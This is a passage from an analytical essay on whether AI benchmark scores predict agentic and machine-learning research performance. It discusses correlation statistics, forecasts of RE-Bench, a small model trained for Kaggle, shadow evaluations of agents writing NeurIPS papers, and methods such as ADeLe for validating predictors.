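when the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread. The question benchmark would still separate small models from large ones, but it would be a poor guide to choosing among the large ones.

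This formula never turns a positive correlation negative, so the negative results need another explanation. Some could be due to chance and others to the choice of models. For example, two benchmarks on Sha and Zhao's leaderboard correlated positively across all models but negatively in a selected group.

A wide range of model ability doesn't explain why Song and colleagues did so much better, since their 14 models were all strong and came out within about a year. Their choice of questions probably helped, because a benchmark's average can hide differences that are clear on its hard questions. Suppose two models both solve the easiest 900 questions on a 1,000-question benchmark, but one solves 30 of the other 100 and the other solves 80. They differ by 50 percentage points on the hard questions but only 5 points overall, 93% against 98%.

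The method ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can also use questions that better agents tend to get wrong. Its success therefore doesn't show that models with higher question scores are better agents.

The stage of training at which models are tested also matters. Qin and colleagues tested base models on the questions but finished models on the agentic tasks. If two developers start from identical base models and only one trains its model to use tools, the agentic scores will differ in a way that no test of the base models could predict. Song and colleagues used the same finished models for both kinds of test and ran all the agentic tasks with the same software, whereas Qin and colleagues relied on published results that sometimes came from different software.

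So a base model's average MMLU score can be nearly useless for choosing among similar models, even if the finished models' answers to a hundred well-chosen questions rank them fairly well.

### Inferring missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether their predictions of missing benchmark scores keep models in the right order. They hid some of the scores on each benchmark and filled the gaps with predictions. In the completed table, 83.8% of pairs of models were in the right order, as were 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

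In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only scores from models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the prediction error because each known score counts as an error of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors.

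Scores on a benchmark were harder to infer if they varied widely between models, if few models had taken the benchmark, or if no other benchmark correlated closely with it. New agentic benchmarks often have few published scores, and Qin and colleagues' comparison suggests that the scores can also vary widely. A benchmark's subject mattered less, since removing all the other benchmarks in the same category did not significantly change the error.

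Typical prediction errors also varied about fortyfold between models. Predictions were worse for models that don't reason before answering, models with low scores, and models without a close match in the table.

These tests are easier than predicting agentic scores from question benchmarks alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random, so a model's results on other agentic benchmarks were often still available for the prediction, much as they were in Zhu's predictive test.

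### Models trained in a new way

The ranking of existing models on an agentic benchmark is therefore fairly predictable, at least when the models resemble those used to fit the prediction method and their true scores differ by several points. Predictions from Song and colleagues' method also depend on testing finished models and running every agent with the same software. Exact scores are harder to predict, and the predicted ranking could also be wrong if it includes a model trained in a new way.

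Leaving out one model at a time doesn't test this well, because for 11 of the 14 models in Song and colleagues' study, the fit still included a close relative from the same company, such as Claude Opus 4.5 when Claude Opus 4.6 was left out. Leaving out all of a company's models at once would be a better test. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a different architecture or kind of training, and recommend refitting the method regularly. They also warn that developers could train on the chosen questions once these are public.

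Zeng and Papailiopoulos found some evidence that such predictions go out of date. When they predicted the newest third of their models, using the middle third gave significantly better results than using the oldest third. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only a minority of the curves that predict performance on particular tasks stayed accurate beyond the models used to fit them.

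Patel and colleagues run expert solutions through a model and record how closely its predictions match the expert's text at each point, so the model doesn't have to solve any problems on the target test. They combined these measurements to rank 18 models on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for how well the models predicted ordinary web text. The models came from six families and had six kinds of post-training, so the method isn't limited to closely related models. But many of the 18 were also used to fit the combination, and all the targets were question benchmarks. Because an expert solution supplies every earlier step correctly, the method also doesn't test whether a model can continue from its own mistakes, as an agent has to.

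If a developer found a new way to train agents that raised their success rate from 50% to 70% without changing their question scores, a curve fitted to older models would still predict 50% and could rank that developer's model too low. Running SWE-bench Verified would reveal the mistake for about $600. No similarly cheap check exists for a research project that takes weeks, and none of these studies tried to predict performance on one.

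## Whether benchmark scores predict machine learning research

A research project can take months, so developers and academics usually test AI systems on shorter tasks that resemble part of one. Machine learning now has many such tests, which differ in how much of the research their designers have already done for the system.

### How close the tests come to research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, survey these tests. The table lists some of them, roughly from the furthest from research to the closest:

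| Test | What the agent does | What it gets at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduces the results of published studies | The question, the method, the code and the data |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past Kaggle competitions | The question, the data and a measure of success |
| RE-Bench | Solves seven research engineering problems | The question, starting code and a measure of success |
| MLS-Bench | Devises improvements to machine learning methods | An existing system, the part it may change and a measure of success |
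| Shadow evaluation | Answers the main question of an unpublished paper | The question |

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions, such as recognising birds from sound recordings. In MLE-bench, an agent builds a model for each competition, and a program compares the model's result with the human leaderboard to decide whether the agent earns a gold, silver or bronze medal.

RE-Bench, which METR created, compares agents with human experts. If $x$ is the agent's result on a task, the score is in essence

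$$S = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{expert}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

where $x_{\text{start}}$ is the result of the starting code and $x_{\text{expert}}$ is the experts' result. If the starting code gets 60% of cases right and the experts reach 80%, an agent that reaches 84% scores 1.2.

A program scores the agent's work in all of these tests except the shadow evaluation, so an agent can often make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that help. Kirgis and colleagues object that much research doesn't work like this. A researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again. A student who did well at Kaggle would probably have learned some of these skills, but an agent can win a medal without them.

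Some developers have instead submitted papers written by AI systems to conferences for blind peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. A system called Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

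Peer review covers the whole of research, but it is an unreliable measure. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. This unreliability limits how well any test can appear to predict research. If a test's true correlation with research quality is 0.6, and only half the variation in review scores reflects quality, the test's correlation with those scores will be about $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.42.

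Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Questions and projects in the same science

The most direct way to check whether benchmark scores predict research performance is to give models questions and projects on the same subject. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) does this in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Models first answer questions tied to particular research scenarios, then carry out projects in which they propose testable hypotheses, run simulations or experiments, and interpret the results.

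Models did consistently worse on this benchmark than on general science benchmarks, and larger models and more reasoning brought diminishing returns. The best model also changed from project to project, so someone who chose a model by its overall score would often have chosen the wrong one. In some projects, models showed promise despite low scores on the related questions, so a low question score is not a reliable reason to rule a model out.

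But those projects don't show that knowledge is unimportant. According to the study, some of the success came from guided exploration and lucky discoveries, and a model that can run many simulations has more chances to make a lucky discovery than its answers to questions would suggest. The results also come from the natural sciences, where simulations and experiments are quite different from machine learning training runs.

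### A forecast of RE-Bench and its outcome

For machine learning itself, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how well future models would do on RE-Bench. They used two steps. They fitted a straight line to predict the best models' general capability from the release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from capability:

$$C = c\,t + d \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1.67}{1+e^{-(aC+b)}}$$

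Here $t$ is the release date and $C$ is the capability. The other letters are constants estimated from the data, and 1.67 is a separate estimate of the highest average score anyone could achieve on RE-Bench.

They measured capability in two ways, by the first principal component of scores on six question benchmarks, including GPQA, and by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes. They first tested both measures on 38 models, by fitting the S-shaped curve to earlier models and predicting the question scores of later ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the principal component, 8.0 with the Elo rating and 14.6 with the release date alone. Both measures of general capability therefore predicted scores better than the release date did, at least on other question benchmarks.

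The forecast used Elo chat ratings because they were available for nearly all the leading models. It therefore tests whether chat ratings, rather than exam scores, predict research engineering. Chat ratings and exam scores have a correlation of about 0.86.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. We can compare both forecasts with the outcome on three benchmarks. Cybench, the only new one, consists of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions.

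| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple agent software | Pimpale and colleagues, best public software | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |

The forecast for RE-Bench was much too low. It put the most likely date for a score of 1, the experts' level, around December 2026, but a model passed that level in November 2025. That date was still inside the 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, but few results would have fallen outside an interval of nearly eight years. The forecast was also based on only eight models' scores.

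We can't tell from the outcome which step went wrong. Models' chat ratings may have risen faster than the straight line, or the same rating may have corresponded to a higher RE-Bench score than before. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast could be too low because reasoning models such as o1 had only just appeared. If reasoning training improved models' research engineering more than their chat responses, the second step, predicting RE-Bench scores from chat ratings, would have failed. Using a general score to predict research depends on that step.

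The scores also aren't directly comparable. The score of 1.13 is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. On the other five, the model had 16 two-hour attempts, and for four of those tasks only the best attempt counted. METR's original study also combined attempts, but Pimpale and colleagues didn't know in detail what software METR had used for the scores it gave them.

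The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. If single attempts average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 16 will average about 1.13. Keeping the best attempt is fair when the agent can see its own score, because researchers also keep the best version of a program. But comparing that figure with another model's single attempts would make a model that is hardly better look much better.

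### What a score above the experts' level means

Even in a fair comparison, an average above 1 doesn't mean a model matches experts at every task. Scores of 1.80, 1.60, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 also average 1.13. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as Google's previous models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three.

Gemini 3 Pro's general scores had risen too. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, it scored 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 145 for Google's June 2025 model, and ranked first at its release. It solved 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 5%. But both models scored 1% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of agents' work. The rise in general capability would have correctly predicted a higher average on RE-Bench, but not that all of the gain would come from two tasks.

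Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as a warning sign that a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The company argues that a model with low scores on such a narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. It judged Gemini 3 Pro's score to be substantially below the alert level, so it seems to have set that level well above the experts' result.

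This use of the test requires only that a model able to automate research would also do well on RE-Bench, not that any model that does well could automate research. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench tasks are unusually "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

Epoch AI also reports that scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, are quite correlated with scores on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but it gives no figure. The eight models in the RE-Bench forecast are hardly enough to estimate one, since a correlation across so few has to exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant. Qin and colleagues found weak and mostly negative correlations between question scores and performance on other agentic tasks.

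### A small model trained for Kaggle

If general ability is what wins Kaggle medals, a small model shouldn't be able to keep up with the best large ones. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, tried to train one that could. They started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The training had three stages:

1. The model learned from records of other AI systems writing code and using tools.
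2. It learned from 636 records of larger models doing machine learning competitions and scientific experiments. If a larger model had found a good solution and then made it much worse, the researchers cut the record off at the good solution.
3. The model practised by reinforcement learning and received a reward after each experiment. A crash that was its own fault earned −1, a bronze or silver medal 1 and a gold medal 2. It gained or lost another 0.2 if its result was better or worse than the one before.

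They then tested the finished model, MLExpert, on 22 MLE-bench competitions that were not among its training tasks, allowing 12 hours for each. Its medal rate rose from 37.9% to 47.0% after the first stage, 62.1% after the second and 72.7% after the third. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from training on machine learning and science tasks.

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5, all much larger models, also won medals in 72.7% of the competitions when run in the same software. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3%. With 22 competitions, the standard error is about 9 points, so this difference means little, but luck is unlikely to explain MLExpert's 35-point rise.

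Without MLExpert, the results fit the idea that general ability predicts engineering. The three small models won medals in 38% to 47% of the competitions, and the six large ones in 64% to 77%. If size made no difference, all three small models would rank at the bottom by chance once in 84 times. MLExpert does not fit this pattern. It is the same size as its base model, and practice with Kaggle competitions is unlikely to have taught it as much general science as the large models know. A forecast based on its size or general knowledge would probably have been near 40%.

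But the extra training taught the model more than how to win Kaggle medals. Du and colleagues also tested it on NatureBench, in which an agent tries to match or beat results published in *Nature*-family journals. In another test, each model wrote software to help a fixed small model, GPT-4.1-nano, solve problems from the AIME mathematics contest.

| Test | Base model | MLExpert | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
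|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, share of competitions with a medal | 37.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| NatureBench, results clearly beaten | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Small model's accuracy on unseen AIME problems | 23.3% | 43.7% | 40.0% | 48.1% |

MLExpert also did better than its base model on 10 of 12 tasks from MLS-Bench, with its average reward rising from 0.322 to 0.425.

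The NatureBench result is the least surprising, because the second stage of training included tasks made in the same way from other *Nature* papers. The mathematics software and MLS-Bench resemble the training tasks less. The share of a gain from test-specific training that carries over, $k$ in the earlier arithmetic, therefore seems to be well above zero here. A high medal rate is still some evidence that a specially trained model can do related work.

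But each of these tasks has a numerical score that the agent can try to raise, so the results can't show whether practice at raising a score also helps with research that has no defined score.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to test that kind of research. An agent receives the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't have memorised the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

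They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions from them may no longer be reliable.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, computing credits for experiments, and web access. It worked through OpenClaw, agent software that isn't tied to one company's models. People extended the deadline by a day, fixed a fault in the software, and asked for clearer writing, but gave no hints about the research.

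The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Both original authors who graded the work were impressed by the engineering. But on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on changing data a 1, which are both rejections.

The logs show how this happened. The agent working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it got some encouraging results from a quick test of one, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

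The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors, all experts who work with AI, to predict the results. Their predictions were roughly right about the research but wrong about the engineering. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and ten of the twelve correctly expected the agent to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on them.

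### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias.

Some of the faults are objective. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15.

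A larger problem is that nobody gave human researchers the same six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked the agents to answer only one question from each paper, and that the agents didn't use the time and money they had. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents needed more resources, but it doesn't show how many human researchers would have passed. If most good doctoral students also failed to write a NeurIPS paper in six days, the result would show that the task is hard, not that AI agents are unusually weak at research.

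The agents also had to hand in a paper. A person who had found nothing after six days might have said so.

To check whether the software or the model was to blame, the researchers repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to test one on a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. The result was again a negative finding with no new contribution.

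### A harder test or a different ability

GPT-5.6 Sol allows one of the closest comparisons between the two kinds of test, because Du and colleagues also ran it in Codex, where it won medals in 72.7% of the Kaggle competitions. So the same model, in similar software, did very well at machine learning engineering and poorly at an open research question.

One possible explanation is that research depends on the same ability as engineering but needs more of it. On the curve from item response theory, a model of ability 2 succeeds 73% of the time at tasks of difficulty 1 and only 2% of the time at tasks of difficulty 6. In that case, engineering scores would still predict research performance. As models improved, they would get better at research later than at engineering, and a model of ability 6 would succeed at half of the tasks of difficulty 6.

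Alternatively, research may need a separate ability, such as judging whether a result is convincing. Then a developer could raise a system's engineering scores to 100% without making the system any better at research.

A single model's results can't separate these explanations, but how the agents failed gives some support to the second. The Opus 4.8 agents didn't run out of technical skill. They had a list of their papers' main faults, the tools to fix them and money left over. Kirgis and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 on both questions without reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the same failures appeared with and without it. If reasoning had also led the agents to abandon weak approaches, the first explanation would look more plausible.

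The researchers disagree about what the agents lacked. Some say it was creativity or judgment, and others think the agents stuck to their first conclusions.

A different kind of explanation is that the model can do the work but its software manages it badly. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built software that decides how to divide a limited budget among research plans. It keeps a tree of plans with their results, and chooses a branch that it has already tested with probability proportional to

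$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{B}{B-U},\,10\right)$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the branch, $B$ is the whole budget and $U$ is the part already used. Suppose two branches have averages of 0.6 and 0.3. At the start $\alpha$ is 1, and the software picks the better branch two thirds of the time. When only a quarter of the budget remains, $\alpha$ is 4 and it picks the better branch 94% of the time. So it explores early and concentrates later, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up most of their ideas in the first hours.

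On 12 AI research tasks, this software made about half as many attempts as AutoResearch, a simpler system, and earned an average reward 10.3% higher on the same budget. A research score therefore measures the model and its software together, so a prediction based on the model's exam score will miss the software's contribution.

But the rule needs a number for $Q$, which the tasks supplied and an open question doesn't. An agent could use an AI reviewer's scores, but in the shadow evaluations the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers deserved rejection, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

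### Evidence that agents already do research

AI agents have beaten people at parts of machine learning research where success is easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several reports of this. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human record used for comparison. In another, a group of agents worked on an AI safety problem, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and improved on a limited human effort. These are research problems, so agents can do more than engineering, but both had a fixed measure of success, as RE-Bench does.

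AI companies also report that their models speed up the companies' own research. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this. In a June post, Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model.

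The companies reported these results themselves, and the results measure something different from a shadow evaluation. In a programming session, a person can choose the problem, notice when the work goes wrong and redirect the model, so the model can save a researcher several weeks without being able to run the project. A language model may also judge work too leniently. In the shadow evaluations, one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. If the model judging Claude's sessions is similarly lenient, the success rate will be too high, though an increase could still reflect real improvement.

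Which test matters most depends on what someone wants to forecast. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of AI development consists of open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known measure. For a company that wants to train the same model more cheaply, a test like RE-Bench closely resembles that work. Suppose such work takes up 80% of a laboratory's time and agents make it ten times as fast. The remaining 20%, which is open-ended research, takes as long as before, so the laboratory becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make the laboratory only 5 times as fast, unless they also learned to do the open-ended research.

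## How a predictor of AI research ability can be validated

Kirgis and colleagues tested two models on open research questions, far too few to show whether exam scores predict research performance. With more models and more questions, a laboratory could compare models' exam scores with their research performance, much as psychologists validate an admissions test. Researchers have fewer models to test than psychologists have students, but they can copy a model, retrain the copy and compare the two.

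### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the research criterion. The laboratory has to decide what counts as good research before it sees any scores. It might choose experts' blind grades for answers to ten unpublished questions. If it decided afterwards, it could pick whichever criterion happened to fit. Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance and reported that two had failed. But Zhu's criteria were other benchmarks on the same leaderboard, so the results leave open whether scores predict professional work that people judge independently.

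2. Collect scores from models of one period, such as six months, and run them all in the same software. In the earlier example of eight models, exam scores predicted research performance across two generations but not within either one.

3. Remove the effect of release date, since models can improve even within six months. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between exam and research scores, and $r_{xt}$ and $r_{yt}$ are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains is

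$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

If exam and research scores correlate at 0.8 and each correlates with date at 0.7, controlling for date reduces the correlation between them to 0.61. This adjustment also removes real progress, so the laboratory should report both correlations. Kearns separated ability from model size in a similar way, and his ability estimates predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than those from an earlier method.

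4. Predict a criterion kept out of the fit. The laboratory leaves out some models, preferably all of one company's, fits the relationship on the rest and predicts the missing research results. Those results must also stay out of any summary score that it uses as a predictor. Zhu recalculated the factors each time a group of models was left out, because factors based on all the data would already contain information about the scores to be predicted.

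5. Compare the exam with a single general index, such as a model's average score on all available benchmarks. If the exam predicts research no better than the average does, it tells us nothing special about research, though it may still be cheaper to run.

### Why ten models are too few

Suppose the laboratory tests ten models and finds a correlation of 0.8. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty with Fisher's transformation:

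$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38, so its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 1.84. Converted back to correlations, the interval is 0.34 to 0.95, so the exam could account for about 12% to 90% of the variation in research performance.

Adjusting for release date makes the estimate even less certain. The remaining correlation is 0.61, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.91, so the exam might add no information about research ability beyond what the release date provides. Testing 50 models would narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.8 to 0.67–0.88. But at the $3,000 per question that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, testing 50 models on ten questions could cost $1.5 million, before paying for experiments or graders. Small samples are common even when the criterion is cheaper to measure.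 For example, Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues that used ten models to compare how well different benchmarks predict GDPval scores.

The laboratory might try to enlarge its sample to 40 entries by running each of its ten models at four reasoning settings. The formula would then give a much narrower interval, 0.65 to 0.89. But a model's four entries share the same network, so anything unusual about that network affects all four. If a model's four entries always got the same scores, the 40 entries would contain no more information than ten.

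Zhu's 96 entries came from 89 distinct models. With only one entry per model, the advantage of several factors over a single average was 0.038 instead of 0.037, so that result doesn't depend on the repeated entries. Separate models from one company may still not be fully independent, because they may share training data and methods.

### Training a model to do better on the exam

To find out what happens when developers start training for the exam, someone has to raise an AI system's exam score and check whether its research performance also improves. Even a precise correlation between the two is not enough.

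Such an experiment is rarely practical with people. Universities would have to coach a random half of their applicants, admit both halves regardless of their scores and wait about ten years. With a model, researchers can make two copies, train one on exam material and the other for equally long on something unrelated, and give both the same research tasks. If $x$ is the exam score and $y$ is research performance, then

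$$k = \frac{y_{\text{trained}} - y_{\text{control}}}{x_{\text{trained}} - x_{\text{control}}}$$

This is the $k$ from the earlier arithmetic on test-specific training, the number of points research performance rises for each point that training adds to the exam score.

Suppose that existing models that score 20 points higher on the exam tend to complete 16 more projects out of a hundred. Training then raises one copy's exam score 20 points above the control's.

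- If the trained copy also completes 16 more projects, the training improved abilities that research depends on. Developers could train for the exam in this way without spoiling the forecast.
- If it completes 4 more, $k$ is 0.2, and the exam score now overstates the gain in research by a factor of four.
- If it completes no more, the earlier correlation came from something else that differed between models, such as their developers' budgets. The exam might still rank models that nobody had trained for it.
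- If it completes fewer, the training damaged something that research needs.

If the exam score doesn't rise at all, the experiment says nothing about research.

Several studies have run similar experiments with other tests in place of research. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other areas, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not raise its scores in every other area. If research behaves like those other areas, $k$ depends on the model as well as the exam, and one experiment couldn't determine it for all models.

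The effect also depended on how many attempts the models had. After training, they were often more likely to solve a mathematics problem at the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training and found that the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach missing from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. A narrower range of approaches could hurt a research agent that tries many ideas, even if its exam score rose, so the research part of the experiment should allow more than one attempt.

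Other studies also find limited transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training modestly improved results on other mathematics tests but didn't readily help with code or science, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on computer-generated mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's results by 9.7% on MATH but only about 0.5% on GSM8K, a similar test. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over better than gains from imitating worked solutions.

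In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict what a machine learning program would output, including its errors and final score, without running it. An agent that used these predictions to choose among candidate programs achieved up to 22.1% higher average performance than the same agent without them, while using less computing for actual runs. So predictions of experimental results can help an agent do research engineering. But a separate model made the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that training an agent to make them would improve its own research.

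*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes another method that would suit the intervention test. A judge model learns from pairs of papers in the same field and year to predict which received more citations, and a second model then learns to propose ideas that the judge rates highly. To complete the test, researchers would have to carry out ideas that the second model proposed before this training and ideas it proposed afterward, as Si and colleagues did with human and AI proposals.

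### Rating tasks and models on fixed scales

Factor analysis derives abilities from the differences between models, so its results can change when the group of models changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that defines the abilities in advance, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

It has 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess. The method works as follows:

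1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how much of each ability a question demands, using written rules with examples for every level. The researchers applied it to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.
2. The model under test answers the questions. For each scale, researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
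3. A separate program learns from that model's results to predict its chance of success on a new question from the question's 19 ratings.

Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Adding hundreds of very hard questions to the test would lower its average score but would not change the 4.3.

The ratings can also explain why a model does well on one mathematics test and badly on another. A small DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical GSM8K problems demand only levels 2 and 1, respectively, and the model solves 90.5% of them. It solves 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5.

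In the published version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested ADeLe's predictions on 15 models, from the very weak Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that ADeLe gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. ADeLe's AUROC averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A Llama model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further than ADeLe's on new benchmarks.

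The 0.75 figure is the most relevant to research because a research project is unlike any of the 20 benchmarks. It may still be too optimistic, because the battery focuses on written questions and has few at the highest level, and the models are now old.

The method is harder to apply to work, because somebody has to rate the work. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) considered it impractical to rate every task employees do, so they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 abilities was to their activities. They then compared the answers with the profiles of six AI systems. This comparison shows how well a system's strengths match a job's priorities, but not whether the system is good enough to do the job, so they also recommend a trial.

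Prunty and colleagues also discuss a possible circularity, since a language model rates questions that language models then answer. They reply that the rater only applies rules written by experts. This is fair, but it doesn't help if the rater overlooks one of a question's demands for the same reason that other models fail to meet it.

For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also predicts success task by task. It treats an agent's ability as the model's ability plus a contribution from the software around the model, so developers could predict how a known model would perform with different software. Information about the existing code, the tests and the official solution improved the predictions. An open research question has no official solution, so a forecaster would have less information to use.

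### Can a model have few factors and an uneven profile?

Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still have uneven profiles, as the earlier example with models A, B and C shows. The ADeLe Team argues instead that these two claims are inconsistent.

Their other argument is stronger. If nearly every model in a group has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability varies too little for factor analysis to find it. For example, if no current model could tell when to abandon a failing project, correlations wouldn't reveal this weakness, but a scale for that ability would show that every model scores low. Someone would have to think of including the scale, though. ADeLe has scales for critical thinking and for the time a task takes, but none specifically for keeping a project on course over several weeks.

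### Work samples and indirect tests

An employer who doubts an exam can ask candidates to do a small part of the job. For AI research, this work sample is a short piece of real research. An indirect test instead measures something that should correlate with research ability, such as knowledge of physics.

| Test | Cost | Resistance to test-specific training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Often under a cent each | Low | Many subjects, but no project work |
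| Predicting the results of past experiments | One response each, once someone has run the experiment | Low if the results are public | Judgment about experiments, but not carrying them out |
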